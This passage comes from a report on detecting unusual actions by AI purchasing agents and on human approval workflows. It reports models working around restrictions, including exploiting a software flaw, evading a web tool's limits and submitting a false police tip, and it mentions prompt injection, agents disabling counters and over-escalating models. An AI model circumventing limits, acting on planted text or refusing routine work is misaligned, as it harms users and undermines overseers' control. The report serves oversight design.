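| $80 | 10 | Two and a half days |

Inflation alone would not matter much, since at 3% a year a $40 order takes more than a decade to reach $57. A new project could raise orders that much in a week. The operator then has to set a new baseline, and should check the recent orders first so that any problem in them doesn't become part of it. A frozen baseline therefore suits agents with steady, repetitive work, such as renewing subscriptions or paying rent.

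Using several time windows is a compromise. The alarm can compare the last ten orders with ten orders from a month (120 orders) earlier and fire if the average has doubled. In the smooth example, this catches 10% growth at the 12th order, as early as the frozen CUSUM. It catches 1% growth at the 75th order, when the amount has reached $84. After an honest increase, the alarm stops by itself within about a month, once the older window includes the new amounts.

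If the comparison looks back L orders and fires when the average has grown by a factor of R, it still misses any steady growth by a factor of less than R^(1/L) per order. For a doubling over 120 orders, that limit is about 0.6% per order, and growth just below it would still double the amounts every month or so. Adding a comparison with the same month last year lowers the limit to about 0.05% per order and also allows for seasonal purchases, but it requires a year of records, which new agents don't have.

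Operators can also let the alarm's limit fall automatically but require a person to raise it. This stops growth at the limit, however slow it is, and needs no statistics, but it interrupts legitimate work whenever the amounts outgrow the limit. Allowing small automatic increases reduces the interruptions but brings back some of the drift. With increases of up to 25% a quarter, a $449 limit could reach almost $1,100 in a year without anyone approving it. Careless approvals can also push the limit up, so each request for an increase should show the original limit and its date next to the current one.

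It also makes sense to stop updating the baseline while the alarm is going off unusually often. Kloft and Laskov show that limiting the false alarms an attacker can cause also limits how far the baseline can shift, because a displaced baseline starts to reject normal data. For the buying agent, this only works if the alarm also checks for unusually small orders. If the baseline has crept up to $1,000, an ordinary $40 order will look abnormal, which is a useful sign that the baseline is wrong.

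A periodic review is better for catching growth too slow to trigger an alarm. Once a month, the manager could compare the current typical order and total spending with those of a year ago. At five minutes a month and $60 an hour, this costs $60 a year. The agent places about 120 orders between reviews, so growth of 1% per order could raise the order amount from $40 to $132 before the manager looked. At 10% per order, the amount would pass $4,000 well before the review, so the review can't replace the faster alarms.

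The manager also needs to judge the orders against something other than the orders themselves. If spending has doubled, a chart of spending will show the increase but not whether anyone wanted it. Spending per researcher or per experiment is more informative, because the agent's purchases don't change the number of researchers. If the laboratory has twice as many people, the growth is probably legitimate, but if the headcount is the same and the storeroom is full of gloves, the manager should look for the fault before resetting the baseline.

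## Can the agent watch itself, or must the check sit outside it?

A chart of rising orders doesn't show whether anyone wanted them, but the buying agent may have that information because it has read the researchers' requests. This is the best reason to let an agent judge sudden increases in its own activity. However, the agent making that judgement may itself be malfunctioning.

### What the agent knows

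Suppose the laboratory is moving to a new building, and the manager asks the agent to reorder every chemical that can't travel. The agent places ninety orders in a day. A counter that records only amounts and times can't distinguish these orders from ones repeated by an agent stuck in a loop, but the agent can because the manager's instruction is in its context, the text the model reads before each step.

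The agent can also stop before any counter would stop it. If a supplier's page contradicts the request, the agent may notice before it places an order, while the action log still looks normal. It can also explain the problem, and "The request was for 100 gloves and this listing is for 100 boxes" is more useful to a manager than a log score of 6.7.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, argue that this kind of self-control should replace outside enforcement as the main safeguard. In their design, the agent consults written rules before every consequential action, then goes ahead, corrects its plan or escalates. Four layers of rules cover the whole organisation, the workflow, the individual agent and the situation. They draw on research finding that employees follow rules they have internalised more reliably than rules enforced by surveillance. *Think Before You Act*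 reports that embedding the rules in an agent's reasoning likewise makes compliance more consistent.

The paper also concedes that language models don't internalise rules the way people do. They have to reread the rules each session because they don't remember them from the last one. This weakens the analogy a good deal, since the research on employees is about people who no longer need to look the rule up.

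### Checking with the same faulty process

An agent that has mistaken boxes for single gloves will probably make the same mistake when it checks the order. The request and the order are both for 100, so the check passes. In a loop, each retry can look sensible on its own, which may be how the ledger agent reached 15,000 calls. If an attacker has hijacked the agent with text on a supplier's page, that text is still in the context when the agent checks whether the order is reasonable. Bandara and colleagues accept that planted text can change how a model interprets its rules.

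Self-monitoring also depends on memory, which the agent may lack. If the buying agent starts a new session every morning, it has no record of yesterday's orders unless software supplies one. In a long session, the software may shorten older steps to save space and lose the amounts. A separate counter needs only a median, a spread and a few running totals, and it can keep them for years. Even when the data are available, self-monitoring can catch slow changes too late, as when the simulated robot often fell before detectors tracking its own prediction errors raised an alarm.

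Bandara and colleagues also note that a model can give different answers to the same compliance question on different runs. This matters most for an agent that keeps trying. Suppose it stops a bad order 95% of the time, but reconsiders the order twenty times while looking for a way to finish its task. If the decisions are independent, it has a 64% chance of letting the order through at least once. A line of code that compares the order with a limit of $449 gives the same answer all twenty times.

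### How often does Claude Code stop itself?

Agents do stop themselves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on harder tasks, but the increase was smaller. Cosmic, a software vendor, puts the rates for the most complex tasks at 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for interruptions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

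Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both kinds of stop. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, slow or doing too much | 17% |
| Because the request was unclear | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
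| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Of Claude's reasons for stopping, only the last closely resembles escalation, and it accounts for about one stop in nine. Of the interruptions by humans, 17% came when Claude was hanging or doing too much. The agent had not stopped itself in those cases, but a simple limit on time or the number of calls might have stopped it.

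Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that a product feature that makes it plan before acting may affect the numbers. Complexity also differs from size. An order for a hundred boxes of gloves is no more complex than an order for one, and a command that loops over two thousand pods can fit on a single line. An agent could therefore ask questions more often as tasks get harder but not as they get bigger.

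The agent's own stops matter more as its users gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, but after 750 sessions users do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, but an interruption may come too late for a command that takes nine seconds. The data cover late 2025 to early 2026 and come mostly from programming, where mistakes are fairly easy to see and undo.

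### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran a more direct test of the decision to escalate. They asked eight models to predict human decisions that were already known: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. Each case included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind.

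The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. Models with higher thresholds ask more often instead of acting.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

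A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means the model would hand over more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. The two GPT-5 models' thresholds differ by 38 percentage points, and the smaller model is more cautious.

The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs, so none of these is wrong in itself. Suppose a review costs $5 and a mistake would lose the whole price of the order. Under the cost rule from the discussion of thresholds, the buying agent should ask about a $40 order when it is less than 87.5% sure and about a $4,000 order when it is less than 99.9% sure. A model with a fixed threshold of 91% would do fairly well on the $40 orders. But it would usually go ahead with a $4,000 order that it had a 5% chance of getting wrong, risking $200 on average to save $5. The agent needs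 a threshold that rises with the amount, and these baseline tests gave the models no costs to respond to.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the accuracy statement and worked out each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations (66%) of model and type of case. On average, they behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, when the true averages were 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average confidence was close to its true accuracy, at 80% against 78%, but it underrated itself by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overrated itself by 27 points on one group of comments.

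*Knowing When to Ask for Help* gives a theoretical reason to worry about this. It proves that the extra cost of a self-escalating agent depends on how well its confidence matches its success rate, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a more sophisticated rule for handing over. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help. In the paper, the agent hands over to a stronger model, but the same problem would arise if it handed over to a person.

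Some of this is fixable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, gave them more room to reason, or did both, then counted how often they made the cheaper choice:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

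Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the stated accuracy, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then made the right choice in every test except one borderline case. The tests included film preferences, which it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the model produced a made-up figure and its score fell to about 84%. So it could learn the arithmetic of escalation quite easily, but it still needed to be given a trustworthy accuracy figure.

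The models tested are not the newest, and the experiment made the decision easier than it would be in practice. It asked the model whether to act or escalate, whereas an agent halfway through a long job has to raise the question itself. The highest cost ratio in the fine-tuning was also only 50, while the ratio for a $4,000 order and a $5 review is 800.

### When a limit becomes an obstacle

An agent may recognise a limit and still look for a way past it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for reading web pages. Anthropic calls most of these cases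 persistence, because Claude went around the restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given.

Working around limits is close to the worst habit a spending agent can have. An agent that works around a web tool's limit might also get around a $500-per-order limit by splitting a $4,000 purchase into eight orders.

In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in the police tip form, writing that it recalled someone who matched the description, although the page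 contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

A size alarm would have missed this too, because the agent submitted one short form at no cost. A rule requiring approval before sending anything to an outside organisation would have caught it. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions could have prevented some of the failures, but points out that users give agents vague tasks every day.

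The report can't show how often Claude goes around a limit, because a report on unintended actions wouldn't normally list the times it stopped. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found one model, Mythos Preview, circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or single outputs. That is rare, but a company whose agents produce a million outputs a day could still see up to a hundred cases daily. Models also differ. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* reports that in more serious incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, one model stopped by itself after reaching a real company's systems, while two others carried on.

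Anthropic responded partly with checks outside the model. It suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

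### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. Two of its examples give an agent facing a large order reasons both to proceed and to pause. An overcautious model "checks in or asks clarifying questions more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". But Claude should also not take "actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if someone asks it to.

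Deleting a production database clearly falls under the second passage. The $4,000 glove order falls between the two. Buying gloves is a simple task, and the supplier may take them back, so a model could follow both passages and still place the order. Neither passage gives a number or mentions the agent's past behaviour.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They make exceptions where errors are severe enough to make predictability critical, and where individual judgement may not be robust enough. A very large payment by an agent that may have misread the catalogue meets both conditions, so their reasoning supports a fixed limit outside the agent. They also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match what their document describes.

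The constitution's top priority may help more than either example. Under it, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, including when people tell it to stop. An agent that reliably stops when told to is useful even if it is poor at noticing when it should stop. The October cases suggest that training has not fully achieved this reliability, at least for restrictions that the model could mistake for technical obstacles.

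### A counter outside, and an agent that can stop early

The two approaches can work together. Software outside the agent measures each action and triggers the pause. The agent supplies the explanation, and it can stop earlier than the counter but can't cancel or postpone the counter's pause. With the laboratory's alarm at $449 per order and twelve orders a day, this might happen:

| What the agent is about to do | Agent alone | Counter alone | Either can pause |
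|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $4,000 centrifuge that a researcher requested | Goes ahead | Pauses | Pauses |
| Buy $4,000 of gloves after misreading the units | Goes ahead | Pauses | Pauses |
| Place a hundred $40 orders in a loop | Keeps going | Pauses at the twelfth | Pauses at the twelfth |
| Buy a $60 reagent whose label contradicts the request | Pauses | Goes ahead | Pauses |
| Pay $400 to a fake shop because of planted text | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

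The agent's column is a guess about a typical case. A good agent would sometimes catch the gloves, and a poor one would miss the reagent. The fake shop gets past both, so catching it requires a list of approved suppliers.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the manager has to review the centrifuge order even though the agent knows that a researcher asked for it. One could let the agent waive such pauses. Suppose the counter pauses 100 orders, of which 8 are unwanted, and the agent would correctly waive 83 of the wanted ones but wrongly waive 4 of the unwanted ones. At $5 a review, the 87 waivers save $435. With a perfect reviewer, they lose money overall once an unwanted order wastes more than about $109. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of bad actions, as in the Anthropic trial, the break-even point is about $800. This counter pauses single orders only above $449, so letting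 the agent overrule it makes sense only when the human review is bad, and in that case improving the review would be better.

The operator can use the agent's knowledge of the task without letting the agent overrule the check. When the manager asks for the moving-day chemicals, the agent can estimate before it starts that the job will take about ninety orders and $6,000. If the manager confirms, the counter uses those figures as the baseline for that job and pauses the agent only when it exceeds them. This one question at the start replaces a pause at the twelfth order and probably several more after it. The agent should make the estimate before it opens any supplier's page, so that planted text can't inflate it. The Hong Kong payroll agent's declared ceiling works similarly.

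### Making the pause hold

A persistent agent may try another approach when an action is paused. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to work this way, giving the agent the reason for a block so that it can try something else. This suits shell commands better than purchases, because an agent blocked from buying might turn to a second supplier or split the order into eight smaller ones. The software should therefore hold every purchase for the same request until the manager answers, and count spending across all the tools that can make payments.

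The agent must also be unable to change or disable the counter. The DN42 agent had full access to its operator's cloud account, so it could presumably have deleted a budget alarm. The buying agent's credentials should not let it change the threshold, the baseline or the log they are based on.

Whether to show the agent its own figures is harder to decide. The fine-tuned Qwen model escalated well only when an outside source supplied the accuracy, and a note such as "this order is 100 times your median" might similarly help the buying agent to stop and reread the catalogue. But a persistent agent can also learn from the note what to avoid. Hiding the limit would give little protection, and less than running totals do, because an agent can work out the limit from a few refused orders.

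The agent's explanation may be unreliable, because the process that misread the catalogue will also write it. The software can itself attach the order, its multiple of the median, the day's total and the researcher's original words, copied from the log. The agent then adds its reason, labelled as its own. If the reason refers to a request that isn't in the log, that may be enough to reject the order.

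Counters fail too. Knight Capital found that its position limit didn't control anything. If the counter doesn't respond, the software should hold any order above a small amount, perhaps $80. The agent's own stops are also a backup. In the ledger case, stopping at the first error would have been cheaper than waiting for any counter.

Early stops use up the manager's time too. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and stops itself on 2% of them, it sends ten requests, which is already more than the manager has time for. One of the Llama models with a threshold near or above 100% could be far worse. The operator should count these stops in the same alarm budget and record how often the manager's answer changes what the agent does, because an agent is asking too often if the answers almost never change its actions.

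None of these studies measured whether an agent notices that an action is much larger than usual. Anthropic's work on Claude Code examined complexity, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined accuracy, and the October report collected failures after the fact. An operator can test this by connecting a copy of the agent to dummy suppliers, switching off the counter and planting the same inflated orders used to test a threshold. Each inflated order needs a matching legitimate order, since an agent that stops at everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If the agent stops at 18 of them, its true rate could still be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

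## Do people decide well when an agent stops and asks?

People who approve an agent's actions dozens of times a day approve nearly all of them, including most of the dangerous ones. They probably decide better when the agent rarely asks, though there is less evidence for this. The agent also has to hold the action until the person answers, because even a good decision by a manager doesn't help if the order has already gone out.

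### Holding the action safely

If the counter pauses the buying agent as it tries to place the $4,000 glove order, the software has to hold the order before it reaches the supplier. It also has to hold any step that depends on the order, such as telling the researcher that the gloves are coming. The agent can carry on with unrelated work. The $4,000 should stay reserved in the budget so that the money isn't spent on another order while the manager decides.

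A pause is harder to handle when it leaves work half finished. If the agent has cancelled the laboratory's standing order for gloves and pauses before ordering the replacement, the laboratory has no gloves on the way. The software should either hold both steps or restore the standing order. A database can undo an unfinished transaction automatically, but for most other tools someone has to work out the safe stopping points in advance.

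If an attacker may be controlling the agent, holding one order isn't enough. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends saving a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then revoking its credentials, then alerting the workflows that depend on it. Copying first preserves the evidence, but an agent as fast as the one in the ledger case could make about forty more calls during a ten-second copy, so the software should hold all the agent's calls first. If the operator stops the program but leaves the credentials active, someone can restart it with the same access. AWS also advises requiring more than one person to restore the agent. These steps would be excessive for a misread catalogue but suit stronger signs of trouble, such as an attempt to pay an unknown seller just after the agent has read that seller's web page.

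Sometimes nobody answers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, typically blocking the action. Blocking an order for gloves is fine, but blocking one for the liquid nitrogen that keeps the laboratory's cells frozen could be disastrous. A better default there would be to buy the usual amount and hold the rest. A long wait can also break the software. On AWS's AgentCore, the wait has to run in the background because a session that stops responding to health checks ends after 15 minutes.

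An approval should cover only the order the manager saw. If the price rises from $4,000 to $5,200 overnight, the software should ask again. AWS also recommends logging who answered, what they decided, and when the request and the answer were sent. The response time is worth watching, because a manager who usually approves within two seconds is not reading the requests.

### What the reviewer needs to see

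A message that asks only "Approve order 1182?" gives the manager nothing to judge. For the glove order, a useful one might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Buy 100 boxes of gloves for $4,000 from an approved supplier |
| Usual size | Median order $40, largest this year $160 |
| Increase | 100 times the median |
| Original request | "100 gloves", from a researcher at 9:14 |
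| Agent's reason | "Restocking as requested" |
| What can be undone | The supplier takes back unopened boxes for a 10% fee |

The increase gives the manager a reason to look closely, and the original request shows the mistake. The return policy shows how much a wrong approval would cost. The manager should be able to change the order to one box, as well as approve or refuse it.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a similar message that describes the action, gives the agent's reasoning, assesses the impact and includes the history of the run. The agent's reasoning is the riskiest of these to include because it could mislead a manager, which is another reason to label it as the agent's own. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from what its auto mode classifier reads because Claude could similarly persuade the classifier to make a bad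 decision. Adding those messages and the tools' outputs made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's instructions.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

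The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also compared the two command by command, which gives this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught 6 of the 116 it missed. If they could have overruled the classifier, they would have let through 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because nobody told the testers that anything was suspicious, and people might read a command more carefully if they know a check has blocked it.

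The testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If impatient testers got through more prompts, they would be over-represented in the late group, and some of the decline would reflect their impatience rather than fatigue.

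Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, and they may have cared less than an engineer would. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The study measured only misses, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers blocked.

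Figures from real use are consistent with the trial. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. A plan describes a whole piece of work and appears less often than a prompt, which may be why people read it. They may also reject plans for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another design, and most of the prompts they approve are probably harmless. So these users are willing to say no, but the figures don't show that they would catch a dangerous plan.

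Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched to a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. An operator who adds pauses can therefore expect some users to look for a way around them.

### When the classifier hands over to a person

Claude Code's auto mode involves a person only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. It then goes back to asking the user for manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, as when Claude runs inside an automated script, the process ends instead.

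This fallback sends the most troublesome sessions to people, who did much worse as reviewers in the trial. They may still catch more than 13.6% here, because the user knows that something has gone wrong and won't have spent the session answering dozens of prompts. Anthropic gives no catch rate for people in this position.

The two limits count blocks regardless of severity, so two blocked attempts to delete a production database would not trigger the handover, but three blocked attempts to upload a harmless file would. It makes more sense for a purchasing agent to hand over at the first block if the payment is large.

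### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times as much. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader had typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684.

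The trader did check the size, but in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that allowed it, and chose to override them without scrolling down. A second pop-up gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The order then passed through the bank's controls as follows:

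| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by fixed limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about fourteen minutes after sending it. The trading system was spreading the sales over the day, which kept the total down. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

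The warnings were accurate but nearly useless. Most concerned orders for individual shares, such as an order that exceeded $50 million or 30% of the share's average daily trading. An order slightly over $50 million and one thirty times as large would each have appeared as one line. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the 711 warnings were for limits that traders could not override, mixed in with hundreds for limits that they could. The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. It should have shown that the order was 4,440 times the $100 million warning level, but because of the missing data it showed only that the total could not be found.

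Traders were also used to this pop-up. After a smaller mistake in November 2020, a trader on the same kind of desk told Citigroup that the pop-up appeared frequently. In August of that year, the bank's auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders in Europe were right to override such warnings.

A better message might have prevented the loss, but the trader clicked through the second pop-up even though it showed a single, correct total. That pop-up did not compare the total with the desk's normal orders, whereas the message to the laboratory manager would include such a comparison. Nobody can say whether a line such as "3,000 times your usual order" would have stopped someone who had just checked the size and believed it was right.

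A fixed limit on the whole basket would have stopped the order whatever the trader clicked. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and the London desk got one of $4 billion eleven days after the accident. An order 60 times the intended size would still fit under the London limit, so catching smaller mistakes still depends on people reading the warnings.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

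Hospitals have for years measured how doctors respond when prescribing software warns them about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates ranging from 46.2% to 96.2% across the studies. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe between 2019 and 2021.

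Overriding an alert is often the right decision. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the 23 studies. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, information the software lacks. The high override rates therefore reflect poor alerts as well as inattentive doctors.

Doctors also sometimes act on an alert they override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Doctors may pick such reasons just to close the window, but if even half of them meant it, the alert changed what those doctors did. This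 is a good reason to let the laboratory manager approve a smaller order, and to record that answer separately from a plain approval.

### Asking less often

Doctors seem to pay more attention to better alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that were linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals and used alerts already screened to remove unimportant ones. Doctors there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, compared with about 12% at the teaching hospital and 8% in Medina. The settings differ in many other ways, so the screening may explain only part of the gap.

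But screening didn't solve the problem. The researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors or other prescribers who overrode the most alerts. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

A few rules often cause most of the needless alerts. At the teaching hospital, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the very severe alerts, or about 19,000. The software caused some of the false alarms by checking for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period. Correcting that rule could remove many false alarms, much as a separate limit for antibodies would in the laboratory.

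Combining many warnings into one message doesn't reduce the number a person has to consider. Citigroup's trader received 711 in one pop-up. If the buying agent tries to place a hundred orders in a loop, the manager should see one line with the number of orders and their total, with the full list shown only on request.

### Typing the amount again

Some websites make people type a project's name before deleting it. A similar step for large payments would at least prevent a reflexive click, but it could easily miss an error like the one at Citigroup. If the trader had been required to retype the number in the quantity field, he or she would have typed 58 million again and the numbers would have matched. Software that compared the trader's intended value in dollars with the true total would have found that the total was more than 7,600 times as large.

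So the manager should enter what they expect before seeing the agent's figure. For the gloves, the software could ask "How many gloves did the researcher need?" and compare the answer with the order. Copying $4,000 from one box to another would show only that the manager had read the figure. Nobody seems to have tested either method on requests from agents, and the extra typing would become another irritation if managers had to do it every day, so it is best kept for the few largest payments.

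### Adding a second person

If two people each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%. That is still poor for twice the reviewing work, and real reviewers aren't independent. Each may assume the other has checked, especially if the second can see that the first has approved.

At Citigroup, two monitoring teams could have raised the alarm. The team that normally watched the trading desk's orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, then followed up four hours later. The trader had noticed the mistake without help, on a risk screen that showed a large position in the wrong direction.

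Pharmacists at the teaching hospital recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. That comes to about 25 changed prescriptions for every 1,000 reviews, which may well be worthwhile when a mistake can kill someone but would not be for a $60 reagent. The pharmacists also had relevant expertise that the software lacked, which is a better reason to involve a second person than wanting another signature.

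### An automatic check before the person

The best evidence supports checking the request automatically before anyone sees it. Besides the trial, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect the work people do in each mode.

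The commands in the trial were also easy to recognise as dangerous. Auto mode missed far more in Ji and colleagues' tests, where vague requests did not state the limits. In tests with Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and systems it was protecting.

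An automatic first check leaves fewer cases for the manager, and AWS suggests that these should be the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous cases take longer to decide, so the five minutes per pause assumed earlier may be too little. AWS also recommends using fixed rules for the final risk classification, because planted text could sway a language model. The checker might therefore be allowed to refuse the glove order but not to release it.

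Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the trial if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system well. But the trial tested routine prompts, and the hospital studies also come from settings where alerts are common, so there is little data on how well an attentive expert handles one important question a week.

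### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to monitor it, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to override its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A pause that left the laboratory with no glove order would fit poorly with the safe-state requirement.

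Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people by their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The article doesn't require a system to pause by itself when an action is unusually large, and it sets no thresholds.

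None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

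Many agents will fall outside Article 14. Summarising the European Commission's draft guidelines, the law firm Arthur Cox says a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses, which do not include buying gloves. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting a listed use among several agents, because under the draft guidelines such systems are assessed as a whole. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary, so its guidance on them may change before the rules take effect.
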